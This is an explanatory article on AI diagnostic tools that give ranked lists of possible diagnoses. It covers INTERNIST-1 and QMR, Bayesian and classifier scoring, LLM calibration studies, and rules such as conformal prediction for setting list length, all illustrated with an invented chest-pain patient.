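# AI tools that offer ranked suggestions instead of one answer, with medical diagnosis as the main case

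## What a ranked-suggestion tool is and why diagnosis uses one

A ranked-suggestion tool is a computer system that gives a person an ordered list of likely answers to choose from. Medical diagnosis is the oldest and best-studied use. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. The program lists diseases that could explain them, usually with the most likely at the top, and the doctor decides which to test for or treat. Researchers have worked on computer aids to diagnosis since the 1950s. The newest aids use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, and can produce such a list from an ordinary description of the case.

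From here on, the example is one imaginary patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and a low blood-oxygen reading. Her doctor is considering pneumonia (a lung infection), pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung) and a strained muscle in the chest wall. Suppose a ranked-suggestion tool puts pneumonia at 60%, pulmonary embolism at 30% and muscle strain at 10%. All numbers for this patient, here and later, are invented.

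### How a list differs from an answer, an alert and an automatic system

Given the same findings, a tool that gives one answer would display only "pneumonia", though it may have computed the same percentages internally. The doctor would not learn that a clot had a 30% probability, and if she rejected pneumonia, the tool would offer her no alternative.

An alert, by contrast, monitors for one condition and either fires or does not. For the patient with chest pain, an alert might fire if the doctor tried to discharge her while her oxygen was below a set threshold. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, summarises a randomized trial in which a computer showed doctors a reminder whenever they ordered a laboratory test that looked redundant. They cancelled 300 of 437 such tests and overrode the reminder for the rest; a chart review found about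 41% of the overrides justified. The doctors only had to decide whether to go ahead with a test they had already chosen. With a ranked list, the doctor has a more open question to answer, which is which of several diagnoses is correct. In its classic form, the list appears only when she asks for it.

Systems that act by themselves, ordering a scan or starting a drug without a doctor, are rare in medicine. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) observe that doctors overwhelmingly use deep-learning tools as assistants, and attribute this to the safety-critical nature of the work and to problems of robustness and fairness in deployed systems.

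The differences between these designs depend partly on how people use them. If a doctor always takes the first item on a ranked list, the list works as a one-answer tool, whatever its maker intended. If she also approves the treatment without checking it, the tool works almost like an automatic system.

### Differential diagnosis

Long before computers, doctors made differential diagnoses, which are lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ordered by likelihood or urgency. A much shortened differential diagnosis for the patient with chest pain is pneumonia, embolism and strain.

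In his 2016 chapter in Berner's *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Randolph Miller, a physician who spent decades building diagnostic programs, describes diagnosis as a process spread over time rather than a single act of matching findings to a disease. The doctor takes a history, forms hypotheses early, gathers more information to test them, sometimes starts treatment before she has an answer, and watches how the patient responds. Two doctors may work through the same case quite differently and get stuck at different points.

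In the example, the doctor asks whether the patient has had a fever or a cough, which would favour pneumonia. She asks about recent surgery or a long flight, since both make clots more likely, and about heavy lifting, which could have strained a muscle. Each answer moves the candidates up or down the list. The low oxygen suggests that muscle strain is not the only cause, because a pulled muscle does not usually lower it. She gives the patient oxygen while she investigates. Miller uses almost the same case to show that treatment need not wait for a diagnosis, since emergency patients who are short of breath get oxygen before anyone knows the cause.

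Doctors have reason to keep more than one possibility open during diagnosis. Different diseases can produce the same findings, so early evidence rarely settles the matter. Doctors also can't collect all the evidence, because, as Miller points out, doing so would take a ruinous amount of time and money, and some procedures, such as a liver biopsy or passing a catheter into the heart, can injure or kill the patient.

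A less likely diagnosis can also be the more dangerous one. Pulmonary embolism is half as likely as pneumonia in this patient, but it can kill quickly and needs a different treatment. Antibiotics do nothing for a clot, and the drugs that treat clots can cause serious bleeding. A sensible doctor may therefore test for embolism first, even though it is second on the list. More than one diagnosis can also be correct, since a patient can have pneumonia and a clot at the same time. A doctor who settles on one explanation too early is liable to stop asking the questions that would have revealed the other.

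Doctors already know how to use a ranked list, which is a large part of why diagnosis became the main use for programs that output one.

### From INTERNIST-1 to large language models

The best-documented of the early programs is INTERNIST-1, which a group at the University of Pittsburgh began in 1971. Miller (2010), who joined the group as a medical student, gives a first-hand account in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, supplied the medical knowledge, and Harry Pople supplied the computer science. Their first version reasoned from the causal mechanisms of disease, but they abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The version that lasted scored diseases by how well the patient's findings fitted each disease's profile. Volunteers compiled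 the profiles from the medical literature, and each took two to four weeks of full-time work.

INTERNIST-1 covered the whole of internal medicine, a remarkable scope for its time, and allowed several diagnoses in one patient. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 published hospital cases. To use it, a doctor had to translate the case into findings from a fixed vocabulary, which eventually reached some 5,000 entries, type them in, and wait while the program worked through its own questions. One analysis typically took 60 to 90 minutes, and only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run one directly.

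Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which Miller and Fred Masarie developed with Myers from the mid-1980s, put the same store of medical knowledge on a personal computer and returned results in seconds or minutes. In Miller's example, a doctor enters fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measurement, and QMR produces a ranked list of 135 possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves, is at the top, and the list also includes a leukaemia and a complicated form of rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor could also enter a diagnosis she already suspected and get back the findings the diagnosis explained, the findings it should have produced but had not, and the checks worth making next.

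DXplain, developed by G. Octo Barnett and colleagues, appeared in 1986 and reached doctors over a nationwide computer network. According to PSNet's *In Conversation with...Joseph Britto, MD* (2007), Britto, a physician, founded the company behind a later program, Isabel, in 1999 with Jason and Charlotte Maude. The program is named after the Maudes' daughter, who had been harmed by a medical error.

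Diagnostic programs did not become a routine part of medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. In 2017, Cahan and Cimino wrote in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that internists still did not widely use diagnostic programs.

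LLMs removed the need for a fixed vocabulary. A doctor can now paste in a case report, ask for a list in plain words, and then ask further questions about it. McDuff and colleagues built an LLM called AMIE for this purpose, and the clinicians in their study asked it roughly three questions per case. The list itself has barely changed. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the doctors received one primary diagnosis and five alternatives, with a warning that the suggestions might be incomplete or wrong.

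### The argument against the "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie of the Pittsburgh group argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that early developers, themselves included, had adopted an over-ambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this had contributed to the poor acceptance of such programs. In this model, named after the oracles of ancient Greece, the doctor brings the patient's findings to the machine, follows its procedure and receives a diagnosis.

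Edward Shortliffe, who had built one of the best-known early medical programs, endorsed the argument a year later. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, he wrote that the oracle model had two faults. It made no use of the doctor's special skill as an observer, and it denied her control of the consultation, so she could not direct the program's knowledge to the part of the case where it would help.

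Miller's later writings add a premise that strengthens the argument. Doctors, he says, rarely face the "global" problem of explaining every finding from scratch. They complete part of the evaluation, get stuck at some step, and can usually finish unaided once past it. The doctor treating the patient with chest pain may only want to know what besides pneumonia could lower the oxygen of a patient whose chest X-ray looks clear. She doesn't need to spend an hour answering a program's questions to find out. QMR was meant for that sort of question. In his 2002 lecture, Miller called the new approach a "catalyst" model, with the clinician as "pilot", and said that evaluators should study the person and the program together, because the program's results alone do not show what happens when a doctor uses it.

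The argument against the oracle model rests on the developers' experience with their own project, which also had practical problems. The program took over an hour and required an account at Stanford, so it would have had few users whatever its design philosophy. QMR is only a rough test of the argument, because it dropped the oracle model and the inconvenience together, but it still did not spread far. The trade outlet HCPLive puts QMR's subscribers at several hundred physicians in its best years, and the commercial version later left the market. This suggests that the oracle model was not the only thing keeping doctors away.

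The argument also supports lists less than it first appears to. INTERNIST-1 could end a session with an unresolved differential diagnosis. Miller and Masarie objected to the division of labour between doctor and program, and a doctor can receive a ranked list as passively as a single verdict. An LLM that takes in a whole case report and returns ten diagnoses is rather close to the oracle in this respect, unless the doctor questions it.

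### Reasons for a list, and a doubt

Advocates of ranked lists usually start with what the doctor knows and the tool does not. She has examined the patient, and may have noticed that the oxygen sensor fit poorly on a cold finger or heard from a relative about a day spent moving furniture, but nobody typed either fact into the program. The program also covers a limited set of diagnoses. Miller describes a successful British system for acute abdominal pain that covered only a handful, nearly all of them potentially surgical. It would have labeled a case of lead poisoning "nonspecific abdominal pain". The doctor therefore has to be able to consider diagnoses the program does not display.

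The doctor may also lack knowledge that the tool has. Miller cites observational research in a teaching hospital that separated the questions doctors know they have from the gaps they do not notice. A doctor who has not thought of pulmonary embolism will not look it up. A list can show it to her without her asking, which a tool that displayed only "pneumonia" could not do.

A list can also show how uncertain a diagnosis is. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of embolism, while another has a 95% chance of pneumonia and a 3% chance of embolism. A one-answer tool would show "pneumonia" for both, though most doctors would handle them quite differently. A ranked list shows the difference only if it includes the probabilities, because the order is the same for both patients.

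Responsibility is another reason to offer a list. In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) assume the user is a "responsible and competent expert" who must answer for the decision whatever the software displayed. A list leaves that person a real choice to answer for, and the law in some places treats a list differently from a single answer. But this accountability does not ensure that the choice will be a good one.

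The main doubt is that the person may choose worse than the tool. A doctor improves on the tool's first option only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first option is right for 70 patients in 100. If the doctor rejects it for 8 of those 70 and finds the right answer lower down the list for 5 of the other 30, she gets 67 right, which is worse than always taking the first option. If the 8 and the 5 were reversed, she would get 73 right.

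In the study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians did much better with AMIE than without it, but still did worse than AMIE alone. The study used 302 difficult published cases. AMIE's own lists of up to ten diagnoses contained the right one 59.1% of the time, compared with 51.7% for clinicians using AMIE and 36.1% for clinicians without it. These figures cover only the lists clinicians wrote, not their final choice or treatment, so the gap between AMIE and the clinicians using it reflects cases where they left off a correct diagnosis that AMIE could have given them.

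## How the options are scored and ordered

Developers have used four methods to rank diseases: hand-built disease profiles with points attached, Bayes' rule, classifiers trained on past patients, and LLMs that write out a list. Getting the order right is harder than getting the right disease onto the list. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in only 29% of cases, about half as often as it included the diagnosis anywhere on its list.

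### Hand-built disease profiles

INTERNIST-1 takes the findings that are present in the patient and those known to be absent, and compares them with disease profiles. In each profile, every finding has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import that doesn't depend on the disease, which is how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1. All these numbers are expert judgments because, as Miller and colleagues explain, the medical literature mostly lacked real frequencies.

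The program converts the numbers into points and adds them up for each disease:

| Rating of the finding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and the disease explains it (evoking strength) | +1 | +4 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| Absent, though the disease often causes it (frequency) | n/a | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Present, but the disease does not explain it (import) | n/a | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

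This example applies the program's actual profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, to an invented patient. She has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 2), jaundice (1) and spider-shaped blood vessels on her skin (2), which together give the disease 24 points. Fever has a frequency of 4 in the profile, and she has none, so the disease loses 15 points. She also has stiff joints, which the profile does not include. If their import is 3, the disease loses another 10 points, for a total of −1. Alcoholic hepatitis could still top the list, because only the differences between diseases' scores matter.

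After sorting the diseases by score, the program identifies which ones compete with the leader. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. If the leader is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program accepts that diagnosis. If not, it prompts the user for more findings and scores everything again, which can change the order. When it has no more useful questions, it displays the remaining competitors from highest score to lowest.

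The scoring worked better than such rough numbers might suggest. The 19 test cases had 43 major diagnoses in total, and INTERNIST-1 correctly identified 25, including those where it ranked the right disease first but did not settle on it. The hospital's doctors identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print identified 35.

One weakness is that related findings count more than once. A patient with a certain bile pigment in her blood usually has it in her urine too. Both findings add points to every disease that explains them, though the second provides little new information. According to Miller and colleagues, this pushes the program towards the most common explanation. Its most frequent fault in the test was crediting a finding to the wrong cause, which happened six times. Once the program had settled on a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's profile to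 it and stopped counting those findings towards anything else.

The points also have no agreed meaning as probabilities, so a doctor can't convert a 40-point lead for pneumonia over embolism into odds. *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* likens evoking strength to precision, the share of patients with the finding who have the disease, and frequency to sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller ran an experiment to test whether either of two probabilistic readings of evoking strength was valid, one based on its definition and the other on its use in the scoring.

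Writing disease profiles is slow, and LLMs may speed it up. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* uses LLMs to produce the profiles. Two experts graded the profiles for four diseases without knowing which text came from an LLM.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule produces probabilities directly. The tool starts with each disease's prior, which is how common the disease is among such patients before anyone looks at the findings. It multiplies the prior by the disease's likelihoods, which are how often patients with that disease have each finding. It then divides each result by the total for all the diseases so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Iliad, an early diagnostic program, ranked diseases with Bayesian methods.

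For the patient with chest pain, suppose the doctor enters two findings, a sharp pain on breathing and low oxygen:

| Disease | Prior | Sharp pain | Low oxygen | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0375 | 53.2% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0210 | 29.8% |
| Muscle strain | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0120 | 17.0% |

These differ a little from the 60%, 30% and 10% given earlier for the same patient, which involved no calculation.

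Strain starts at 80% because most patients with chest pain in this invented department have pulled a muscle. Sharp pain fits strain less well than it fits pneumonia or embolism, but strain still leads at 68.6%, with pneumonia at 21.4% and embolism at 10.0%. Low oxygen then moves strain from first to last, because only 5% of patients with a strain have it, compared with half of those with pneumonia and 60% of those with an embolism. Embolism fits both findings best, and ranks below pneumonia only because pneumonia was three times as common to begin with.

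Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the findings are independent given the disease. For example, pneumonia patients with sharp pain must be as likely to have low oxygen as those without it. Statisticians call a method with this assumption "naive Bayes". Suppose the doctor measures the oxygen again with the same sensor and enters the second reading as a new finding. The tool then counts the same evidence twice, as INTERNIST-1 did. It multiplies by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.05 again, and strain drops from 17.0% to 1.9%, though the doctor has learned almost nothing.

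A failure of independence can also change which disease comes first. If every number in the table stays the same but all embolism patients with low oxygen also have sharp pain, 60% of embolism patients have both findings. If only 15% of pneumonia patients have both, embolism moves into first place with 46.5% and pneumonia has 34.9%. Multiplication had implied 42% for embolism patients and 25% for pneumonia patients. A tool that stores each likelihood separately cannot detect this dependence between findings. It could store the frequency of every combination, but 20 yes-or-no findings have over a million combinations, and no hospital has seen enough patients to estimate them all.

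Even so, naive Bayes can do surprisingly well with poor inputs. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a ranker that picks out the medical concepts in a question, counts how often each appears with each diagnosis in a huge collection of text, and combines the counts into a naive Bayes score. It answered 52.7% of a set of diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 54.9% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a small LLM. Larger LLMs do much better on medical exams, so this result doesn't show that these counts are enough.

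### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from the records of past patients whose diagnoses are known. Its inputs might be age, blood pressure and laboratory values, or the pixels of a scan. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on those patients, so nobody has to estimate a likelihood by hand. A classifier can also learn that two findings usually occur together and give the pair less weight than two unrelated findings.

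Many classifiers are neural networks, which produce a raw score for each disease. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 2.0 for pneumonia, 1.4 for embolism and 0.8 for strain become 54%, 30% and 16%. Doubling the raw scores would keep the order but change the percentages to 72%, 22% and 7%.

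Softmax therefore produces numbers that look like probabilities even when they are not calibrated. If a tool is calibrated, about 30% of the options it puts at 30% prove correct. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that softmax does not ensure calibration, and that limited or biased training data can make the scores even less reliable.

Developers can often correct the percentages after training. In temperature scaling, they use past cases that the network was not trained on to find a single number to divide its raw scores by, so that the percentages closely match the outcomes. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, so temperature scaling cannot correct a list that ranks the wrong disease first. It may also leave the percentages wrong for particular groups of patients. Hullman and colleagues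 note that some methods calibrate the percentages for every group at once, but need an impractical amount of data when there are many possible diagnoses.

### An LLM that writes the list

An LLM takes the case description as text and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and selects one, often with some randomness. In a single-pass list, it might write "pneumonia" first, then generate the second diagnosis with the first as part of its input, and so on. The diagnoses are ranked in the order the LLM writes them, and unlike the other methods, this one has no separate step that scores every disease on a common scale.

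The simplest way to score the options is to ask the model how likely each one is to be correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that requests the best few guesses and a probability for each. A developer with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead choose a set of candidate diagnoses in advance, give the model text that stops where the diagnosis belongs, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the candidates at that point, as in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026).

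Single-pass lists can be weak beyond the first item. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 written cases. The models did well on the final diagnosis, but their lists of possible diagnoses were persistently too narrow. The order can also change if the doctor runs the same prompt again.

Some tools deal with this variation by sampling several lists and merging them. Suppose that three runs give:

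- pneumonia, embolism, strain
- embolism, pneumonia, strain
- pneumonia, strain, embolism

One merging rule gives a disease 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. Pneumonia gets 2.5 points, embolism 1.83 and strain 1.17, or 45%, 33% and 21% of the total. A public collection of skin photographs uses this rule to combine the opinions of up to three dermatologists. Unlike the opinions of different dermatologists, three samples from one model will tend to share that model's mistakes. The percentages measure how consistent the model is, and it can be consistent even when it is wrong.

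In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, sampling several answers and merging them raised the models' confidence scores by about 35% compared with a plain prompt, but high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement between samples, because earlier work had found this better than the alternatives in medicine. The strongest models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and two from DeepSeek, were still overconfident, and the smaller ones were worse.

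With retrieval, the tool searches a library of textbooks, guidelines or case reports for passages that match the patient's findings and adds them to the prompt before the LLM writes its list. These passages can lead the LLM to include a rare disease it would otherwise have left out, or give it a fact more recent than its training. The search can also return a passage about the wrong disease, which may lead the LLM to rank that disease higher.

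### Whether an LLM's order and confidence track probability

Researchers usually measure whether correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones, and whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure of how well scores separate correct answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model gave every answer 80% confidence and half were right, the error would be 0.30.

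A model can score well on AUROC and badly on calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the probabilities from a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811. But the model was markedly overconfident, which gave it a calibration error of 0.331.

Probabilities can be fairly well calibrated and still be no use for ranking patients. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records from 660 patients to test two LLMs, which estimated each patient's probability of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. The probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance. Yet for sepsis their calibration error was 0.07, slightly lower than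 the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records. All the LLM probabilities lay between 0.323 and 0.337. Since 43% of the patients had sepsis, giving everyone a probability of about a third was not far off on average, but it could not distinguish one patient from another.

Asking the LLMs for a percentage worked no better. The average AUROC was 0.509, and the calibration errors for heart failure were 0.59 and 0.77, compared with 0.10 for the classifier. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the prompt, one model's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01, which suggests that the low error was more luck than skill. The models seem to have held more information than their answers expressed, because a classifier trained on their internal representations of the patients performed almost as well as the conventional one for sepsis. Both LLMs are old by 2026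 standards, and they were given strings of laboratory values, which LLMs tend to handle less well than a written case. Gao and colleagues also tested one disease at a time, which is a different task from ordering a list.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested ranked lists. Three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave up to three diagnoses for patients' photographs of their own skin, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each diagnosis. Across 318 cases, diagnoses with higher confidence more often matched one given by at least one of three dermatologists. But even at a rating of 5, the match rate was only 67% for Google's model and 47% for OpenAI's.

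The model's confidence in its first-ranked diagnosis hardly changed from case to case. It averaged 4.1 to 4.2, and its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was between 0.05 and 0.18. The ratings therefore probably reflect position on the list more than anything about the patient. A clinic that referred patients to a specialist whenever the model's confidence was low would miss many of the cases the dermatologists found hard.

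The claim of overconfidence in this study depends on reading 5 out of 5 as 100%, though nobody told the models to use the scale that way. It also depends on treating dermatologists as the standard, though they often disagreed with each other. The flatness of the ratings is more troubling because it doesn't depend on reading 5 as 100%.

Calibration also varies between models and between kinds of case. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of four blistering diseases of the mouth, reports a calibration error of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was mildly underconfident overall, with 75% to 85% confidence in conditions where its accuracy was usually 100%. However, it was overconfident on a set of cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease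 and depression, where its confidence was 73% and its accuracy 44%. That set had only nine trials, so the figures are rough, but a good average can hide poor calibration in the ambiguous cases where a doctor is most likely to want help.

Overconfidence is also the more common finding outside diagnosis. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of varied tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that, on medical exam questions, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence, and GPT-4o's calibration error was under 10%. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may not hold for hospital records.

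A ranked list also raises the problem of how to divide probability among the alternatives. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) describes a test with brain and spine imaging cases in which models request scans one at a time. After each scan, they give four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. The score adds the probability placed on the correct diagnosis or on alternatives that physicians would accept, and subtracts the probability placed on anything else. A model that puts 50% on the right disease, 20% on a reasonable alternative and 30% on two poor ones gets 0.4. The paper reports that some of the 13 models tested updated their uncertainty poorly as evidence came in. The score measures plausibility more than calibration, since a model that puts 100% on an acceptable but wrong alternative gets full marks.

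Training can help models recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model did so correctly about 6% of the time, while models fine-tuned for the task reached 59% to 66%. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that uses an LLM's probabilities only as relative signals. The system put the right diagnosis first in 62.5% of cases with the probabilities and 61.0% with the ranking alone, so the probabilities added little.

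On this evidence, a doctor has some reason to think an LLM's first suggestion is more likely to be correct than its third, but much less reason to treat a stated "60%" as a 60% chance unless someone has checked that model's percentages against outcomes in patients like hers.

### Failures common to all four methods

A tool cannot rank a disease that it does not include. Miller and colleagues estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Many hospital patients have several major diagnoses, and the program included all of them in only 19 of the 42 cases reviewed for the test. A tool that uses Bayes' rule divides a missing disease's probability among the diseases it does include. Suppose that 2% of the chest-pain patients have a collapsed lung, that this leaves strain with a prior of 78%, and that 90% of collapsed lungs cause sharp pain and 50% cause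 low oxygen. The patient's chance of a collapsed lung is then 11%. A tool that included only the original three diseases would still show percentages that add up to 100. An LLM has no fixed catalogue, but it may never list a disease that was rare in its training text.

The order also depends on what the doctor enters. If the low oxygen reading came from a poorly fitting sensor and the patient's oxygen is normal, the correct figures are 82% for strain, 13% for pneumonia and 5% for embolism, so the one wrong entry reversed the order. If the doctor leaves the oxygen reading out, strain is first with 69%.

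Giving an LLM more correct information does not always help. Dolphin and Knowles gave their models the patient's age, symptoms and other details as well as the photographs. Across 78 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed more with the dermatologists on all four of the study's measures when it had these details, while Gemini 3 Flash agreed less on all four.

Base rates may come from the wrong population. On a surgical ward, where patients lie still for days and clots are common, the true priors might be 20% for embolism, 20% for pneumonia and 60% for strain. The same two findings would then make embolism the most likely diagnosis, at 59%, but a tool that still used the emergency department's priors would put pneumonia first. *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* argues that Iliad's ranking is only a crude guide because incidence varies from place to place, and that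 a disease's probability must therefore be very small before a doctor can rule it out. A trained classifier learns the base rates of the hospital that supplied its records, while an LLM learns whatever rates its training text implies, and published case reports over-represent unusual diseases.

A list ordered by likelihood can put the most dangerous disease too low, so the doctor in the emergency department might test for embolism before pneumonia. Suppose that missing an embolism does four times as much harm as missing pneumonia. Multiplying each percentage probability by the relative harm gives 119 for embolism and 53 for pneumonia, so embolism comes first. If the tool had overstated the probability of embolism and the true figure were 10%, the result would be 40, and pneumonia would come first. The doctor can weigh danger against likelihood only if the tool shows its probabilities and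 they are roughly right.

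## How the length of the list is set

Once a tool has ranked the diagnoses, it needs a rule for how many to show. A short list is quick to read but may leave out the correct diagnosis. A long one takes more of the doctor's time and may lead her to order tests the patient doesn't need. A developer can fix the number of options, set a minimum probability, derive the cut-off from past cases by a method called conformal prediction, or weigh the harm of missing each disease. Bayes' rule gave the patient with chest pain a 53.2% probability of pneumonia, 29.8% of embolism and 17.0% of strain. From those figures, the four rules can produce different lists:

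| Rule | Setting | List for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Two options | Pneumonia, embolism |
| Probability cut-off | At least 10% | Pneumonia, embolism, strain |
| Conformal prediction | 80% coverage | Pneumonia |
| Harm | Missing embolism is four times as harmful as missing pneumonia | Pneumonia, embolism |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list. A rule that lists every disease has 100% coverage, so high coverage means little unless the lists are also short enough to use.

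### A fixed number or a fixed cut-off

With an LLM, a developer can fix the length by stating it in the prompt. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) caps each list at seven diagnoses. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a system that typically lists four. The system rejects synonyms and does not list a disease together with its own subtype, which matters because one duplicate would waste a quarter of a four-item list.

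A fixed length doesn't adjust to how hard the case is. A patient with a 95% chance of pneumonia gets as many options as one with four almost equally likely diagnoses. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the developer also can't choose an error rate in advance. She has to pick a length and then count the misses on past cases. On their three non-medical tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, lists of three had 94.4% to 98.3% coverage. Conformal lists had 91.8% to 98.2% coverage with an average of 1.7 to 2.5 options, and people chose more accurately from them.

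A probability cut-off lets the length of the list vary. For the patient with chest pain, a minimum of 10% keeps all three diagnoses, and a minimum of 20% drops strain. *MedClarify* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.1 on an LLM's confidence scores to keep implausible diagnoses off its list. Another version adds diagnoses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 90%. Pneumonia and embolism add up to 83.0%, so this patient's list would also include strain.

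If the probabilities were calibrated, the 90% version would cover at least about 90% of cases. In practice, it can cover far fewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared lists for retinal diseases before and after a conformal correction. Coverage of the uncorrected lists never exceeded 37.33%, and in the worst set of results it was at most 0.20%. The correction brought coverage close to the target without changing the probabilities.

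### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set the cut-off. The resulting list is called a prediction set, and its length varies from case to case. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer first chooses α, the share of cases in which she will accept a miss. She then takes these steps:

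1. Collect *n* past cases that the model did not see in training and whose correct diagnoses are known.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the tool gave the correct diagnosis. The score is near 0 if the tool was confident and right, and near 1 if it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
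4. For a new patient, calculate 1 − *p* for every diagnosis and list those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine past patients have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the developer sets α at 0.2 to get 80% coverage. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70, so the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. For the patient with chest pain, pneumonia stays on the list, but embolism, at 29.8%, falls just below the cut-off.

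If the developer wanted 90% coverage, the position would be the ninth, the threshold would be 0.90, and all three diagnoses would stay on the list. For 95% coverage, the position would be the tenth, but there are only nine scores. No threshold would be high enough, so the tool would have to list every diagnosis.

The guarantee requires the nine past patients and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, as with shuffled cards. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If all ten scores differ, hers is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. When it is, at most seven past scores are below it, so it can't exceed the threshold, which is the eighth-lowest past score, and her correct diagnosis is on the list. Ties can only raise the coverage.

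A poor model can still reach the target coverage, but it needs long lists to do so. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two LLMs, Qwen and Jais, on multiple-choice questions. Coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. At a 90% target, Qwen's lists contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. Jais's lists contained 86% and 89%, close to the 90% that random selection would need.

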